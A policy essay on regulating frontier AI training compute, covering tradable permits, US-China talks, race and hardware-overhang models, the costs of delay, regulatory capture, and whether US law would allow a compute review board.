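Governments could also cap the total compute used for training and let companies trade permits, as power stations in some countries trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. Suppose they issue permits for 10²⁷ FLOP a year, half to each of two companies. After chip costs, another 10²⁶ FLOP would earn the first company $400 million and the second $200 million. If the second sells permits for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $300 million per 10²⁶, each company gains $200 million, and the total compute permitted stays the same.

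But the first company can now do a run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶. Compute is probably more dangerous when one company puts more of it into a single model, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A trading scheme would therefore need a limit on the size of each run as well as on the total. Whoever set the number of permits would have budget authority over the total, but price would determine which projects got the compute, and no one would have to consider whether those projects were safe.

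The company's planned run would fare very differently under these arrangements.

| Proposal | A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Who controls the hardware budget |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Illegal | Companies, within any limit the US and China set on chip production |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Legal if registered, with regular permission | Companies buy chips; the governor decides whether they may keep running |
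| Intelsat for AGI | Legal outside the project, since it is below 10²⁷ FLOP | The project for its own chips, by simple majority; companies for theirs |
| Open global investment | Legal unless the host government blocks it | The company's directors and managers |
| Tradable permits | Legal if the company holds enough permits | Whoever sets the total; the market divides it |

### What the US and China have agreed

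In late September 2026, when President Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. China's foreign ministry described the dialogue's subject as the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House had not said when the incident channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

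On 11 November the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that work had begun with the creation of a US-China dialogue on AI. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He did not report the results of any session.

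Limits on compute do not appear in any of these accounts. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but no comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow. The US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres took effect eight days after Bessent's remarks were reported. For now, the US is limiting China's compute through its own licences rather than negotiating a limit on both countries.

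An incident channel could still be a first step. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between the two governments as preparation for a treaty, and their staged plan for reaching one begins with joint declarations and greater openness. But a hotline depends on governments learning about incidents in time. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the US, only state laws currently require this.

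## Competitors, stored-up hardware and concentrated power

A board could judge every application well and still make AI development more dangerous, because developers it cannot regulate respond to its decisions. It could also hold back useful work or put too much power in a few hands, and a court might rule that it has no legal authority.

### When a refusal helps a rival

Critics of pauses argue that a company that stops only lets a less careful one take the lead. A hypothetical example shows when this is true. Two equally matched developers each plan a large training run, and each can wait for a safety review or start at once. A developer that finishes first earns 12 units, and if they finish together, each earns 6. Each run that skips review also adds a risk of an accident, which lowers both developers' expected earnings by 2 units, whoever causes it.

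| One developer's choice | Earnings if the rival waits | Earnings if the rival starts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for review | 6 | −2 |
| Start at once | 10 | 2 |

Each developer earns more by starting at once, whatever its rival does, so both start and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had waited. A board that could stop only one of them would leave that company with −2 and its rival with 10. But it would also cut unreviewed runs from two to one, making an accident less likely unless the rival responds by adding more risk than the board's refusal removed.

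The result changes if the developers expect greater harm. If each unreviewed run cost each of them 8 units instead of 2, a developer whose rival waited would earn 4 by starting at once and 6 by waiting. If the rival started, the developer would earn −10 by starting and −8 by waiting. Both would therefore wait even without a rule. They switch to waiting when the expected loss from each run reaches 6 units, half the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled AI and uncertainty about the technology. Developers who think the danger is small will still race, and one such developer is enough to start a race.

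Safety research may not end the race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. When the danger is low enough, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by slowing down alone. Even very fast safety research does not remove that equilibrium.

A developer with a lead loses much less by waiting. If one developer in the example is six months ahead and the review takes two months, it can wait, still finish first and earn the full 12 units. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. On those figures, the racing argument is a weak objection to a review that takes weeks but a strong one to a refusal that lasts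 years. The argument is also stronger for competition between American companies, whose leads over one another are shorter.

A shared rule works even when neither developer has a lead. If both face a penalty of more than 4 units for skipping review, waiting becomes the better choice for each, and both end up with 6 units instead of 2. Companies that believe the danger is real therefore have a reason to ask for such a rule. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small to make a developer delay a frontier run for review, and no American penalty reaches a developer that works entirely in China.

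A board should also expect a delayed company to cut corners on safety later. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Choosing unsafe development earned a player more and moved them forward 1.5 steps instead of one. The leader at the end won a large prize but could lose everything to a setback. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option. The game did not include harm to anyone else, so it may not show how managers would behave with lives at stake. Still, a board should not relax its conditions to help a company make up lost time.

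### What a halt does to the next run

If a regulator stops training but lets developers keep buying hardware, the next run can be much larger than the one it stopped. Critics use the term "hardware overhang" for compute that developers could put into training as soon as a halt ends.

Suppose a regulator halts all large training runs for a year. Meanwhile, the available compute grows fivefold, about as fast as the largest runs have been growing, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The first run after the halt can then have 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute of a run before it. A company that wanted to use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could now use 1.5 × 10²⁷ and get results that would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁷ a year earlier.

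| What the regulator limits | Growth in compute in a year | Growth in effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 5× | 15× | 225× |
| Training runs, with purchases slowed | 1.5× | 4.5× | 20× |
| Training runs and all purchases | None | 3× | 9× |

Effective compute might also have grown fifteenfold without the halt, but developers would have trained several models along the way, and they and the board could have learned from each one. A fifteenfold increase is almost four doublings, so a board that reviewed a project at every doubling would have held three reviews before the last step.

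This is the best argument for letting a board control computing budgets rather than only approve training runs. A board that can only refuse runs will face a larger request each year, from a company with more chips standing idle or doing less valuable work. If the board can also limit purchases, it can reduce the jump from 15-fold to threefold, and the company will have less spending to recoup.

However, the limit has to come early, because chips that companies ordered before the halt would keep arriving during it, and data centres they had already leased would keep opening. To hold compute steady for a year, a board would have to restrict orders well beforehand or delay deliveries. The limit must also cover every large buyer, because a chip maker that loses one customer can sell to another.

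The fifteenfold figure is probably too high. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year, which would make the jump about tenfold. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that impressive new systems attract more researchers. A halt would interrupt that inflow, so developers might not catch up fully. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that the jump is a side effect of the delay, and that critics should not assume it outweighs the delay's direct effect.

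Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for a similar catch-up after pauses in other technologies and found none. A commenter on the post suggested warships as a counterexample. The Washington naval treaty almost ended the construction of battleships, and after the treaty system collapsed in 1936, countries built 10 new battleships and 141 aircraft carriers. But governments would have built warships then anyway because of the Second World War. A reader of AI Impacts pointed out that AI may differ from Heninger's other cases because chips keep getting cheaper during a pause.

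Extra hardware can even make a restart safer. Gan's model covers 18 months in which AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Each month with a capable system adds risk, and so does each step up in capability. A year's pause at the start adds months with a fairly safe system, and the extra hardware then lets the developer pass through the more dangerous levels faster. In the model, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. A pause that starts after month 13 raises the chance. Gan assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. Critics of overhang fear that it does, and the result could reverse if they are right.

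In the same scenario, compute quadruples during a one-year pause. The developer can then match the progress it would have made with half its original chips by using an eighth of its new total, and put the rest into safety research. A board could require this only if it divided chips among teams as well as approving runs. It would also have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, which is difficult. A limit on purchases is easier to enforce, but the developer would not have the extra chips to use for safety research.

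Growing compute also weakens agreements between rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which a follower would at first need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but less than six after two years of compliance. The agreement can support a review date no later than about month 19, or month 25 with matched safety research. In the model, rivals still have a strong reason to attempt a pause, because the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if they race and about 7% if they pause for two years. These figures depend on assumed dangers and are not measurements.

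Matthew Barnett warns in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a longer pause produces a larger jump, so people may become afraid to end it. The last column of the table supports his concern. A board can reduce the problem by letting training resume in stages, starting at the size of the run it stopped and testing a model after each doubling. Companies with full data centres would press the board to go faster.

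### Incumbents and officials

Review costs a large company proportionally less than a small one. If an application costs $10 million to prepare, it adds less than 1% to the cost of chip time for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but more than 70% for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. An exemption for small developers removes most of this disadvantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating only the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than particular models or uses. A small company with a dangerous biological tool would then avoid review, so the exemption would need to exclude such tools.

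Limits on hardware favour incumbents more than licences do. If every company had to stop buying chips today, the owner of a site equivalent to 760,000 H100s would keep its chips, and a newcomer would have none. A board could let each company buy its first 10,000 chips without restriction. A newcomer would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with that many chips, which would leave time for a review before it reached the frontier.

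Funding a regulator through fees risks capture, in which it begins to serve the companies it supervises. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an American regulator to license frontier developers and suggests that they could pay for it through fees, as drug companies do at the Food and Drug Administration. If five developers paid equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget, and the regulator might hesitate to refuse one of them. It would be safer if Congress set the budget in advance and companies paid the same fee whether or not the regulator approved their projects. Scaling the fee to the compute requested would also reduce it for smaller applicants.

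An honest board would still have a lot of power over a valuable technology. The US government used a similar power in June 2026, though over access to finished models rather than training. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

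The danger may have been real, but outsiders could not judge the decision. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was not public and that people disputed what prompted it. He adds that a series of such decisions can come to work like a rule without anyone having debated it as one.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, then received approval for a broad launch in July. The think tank warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. It proposes letting the executive restrict models temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override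 by Congress.

The libertarian Cato Institute considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI. But it points out that such approval must at least rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and that it gives applicants due process, unlike the White House's approach. Critics with very different politics therefore prefer a formal procedure to private letters, which is a point in favour of a board that Congress creates by law.

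Courts could check whether such a board had followed its procedures and had evidence for its decision, without repeating the technical assessment. Ordinary lawsuits would be too slow for an emergency. The restrictions on Anthropic's models, for example, lasted only 18 days. An emergency order could instead expire after, say, 30 days unless the full board renewed it and published its reasons.

Dividing authority is a further protection, because an office that both distributed chips and refused them on safety grounds could reward allies and call the result a safety decision. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under a national-defence law was going to projects with Republican support. A safety board that can refuse a request but cannot give the chips to someone else has fewer ways to reward allies.

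Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. This is a serious objection to a treaty body that has inspectors everywhere and controls the world's chips. It is a much weaker objection to a national board that answers to courts and a legislature, although such a board cannot stop developers abroad.

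### What delay costs everyone else

A refused project might have led to new medicines or cheaper services. Suppose it would have saved 100,000 lives a year. Each month of delay would mean about 8,300 more deaths. The delay is worthwhile if each month lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by more than about 1 in 12,000. In practice, nobody knows either number, and supporters of a project will tend to overstate its benefits. A refusal also leaves existing models in use, so the public loses only what the new model would have added.

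Public officials are likely to be too cautious, and managers not cautious enough. A manager sees what each idle day costs. An official gets the blame if an approved model causes an accident, while people who would have benefited from a refused model may never find out. Requiring the board to estimate and publish the benefits lost through each refusal would make that loss harder to ignore.

Gan estimates how much value customers lose when a developer does only safety research for a year, then resumes at its original pace and gives all its spare compute to safety. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even assuming that safety research is less productive than in the main scenario. If the regulator has better evidence that safety research works, another version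 of the plan reduces customers' loss to 4.1%. These numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the comparison is more useful than the exact percentages.

Delay helps only if somebody uses the time well. In Gan's scenario, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety slows capability research. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems. A board that orders a delay should therefore say what work it expects during that time and what result would end the delay.

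Other licensed industries offer limited evidence on whether licensing AI projects would do more good than harm. American aviation has strict approval rules, heavy traffic and very few deaths, so approval need not stifle a large industry. But airlines also have commercial reasons to avoid crashes, so the death rate alone does not show how much the approval process improved safety. Drug regulators can count side effects in a trial, whereas an AI board would be trying to prevent a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

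### Whether US law would allow it

No existing American statute clearly lets an agency ration compute for safety. In a July 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI concluded that the government could not use current law to license AI hardware, training and release, although several laws could cover part of this.

The Defense Production Act comes closest, because it lets the president allocate resources for national defence. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritise different work. LawAI thinks this unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic officials used the Act to speed up production of masks and ventilators.

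Another part of the Act could help with the racing problem. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that serve national defence and have the president's approval. LawAI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause, or to agree on how fast to increase the size of training runs. The agreement would bind only the companies that joined.

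Even modest uses of the Act are controversial. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that President Biden stretched the law when he used it to require reports on AI models. LawAI finds the main legal arguments against the reporting rule dubious but agrees that this use of the Act was unusual.

The Act can also work against safety. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic open its technology to unrestricted military use. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator said in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had ever used the law to make a company supply something the company considered unsafe.

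The Act is not a stable basis for a permanent board either. Congress had extended most of it only until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill to extend it by five years would also add conditions on the allocation power, which could make it harder to ration chips. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, considered and dismissed two other statutes as grounds for compulsory vetting of models: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act.

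Export law is poorly suited to governing domestic compute because it concerns transfers to foreigners. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic stretched the law by treating a model itself as controlled technology and online access as an export. Both were firsts, according to Mondaq. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

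Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a new law, but companies could still challenge that law under the Constitution. EFF, a digital-rights group, compares restrictions on AI models with the encryption controls of the 1990s, which it fought in court by arguing that code is speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, and that a licensing system could probably survive. Its publisher describes the paper as a starting point for future work. A limit on buying chips affects speech less directly than a ban on publishing a model, so it should be easier to defend.

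Some campaigners want legal protection for computing. The State Policy Network's *Right to compute explained* argues that governments should need a narrow and compelling reason to restrict lawful computing. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, bases similar protection on rights to property and free expression. Passing the bill could make it harder for a state to create its own compute board, but state law cannot override valid federal law.

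Current lawsuits may affect what a board can make companies publish. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. According to a second Lawfare article, the outcome may depend on how strictly the court examines compulsory disclosure, and the standard it applies could affect other transparency laws. A requirement to report confidentially to a board might be harder to challenge than a requirement to publish.

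The timing of a refusal probably matters in court as well. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* notes that due process requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A company could make a similar claim about hardware. If a board orders it to switch off chips it has already bought, the company can argue that the government has taken its property and owes it compensation, whereas a company that is refused before it signs for a purchase loses only an opportunity.
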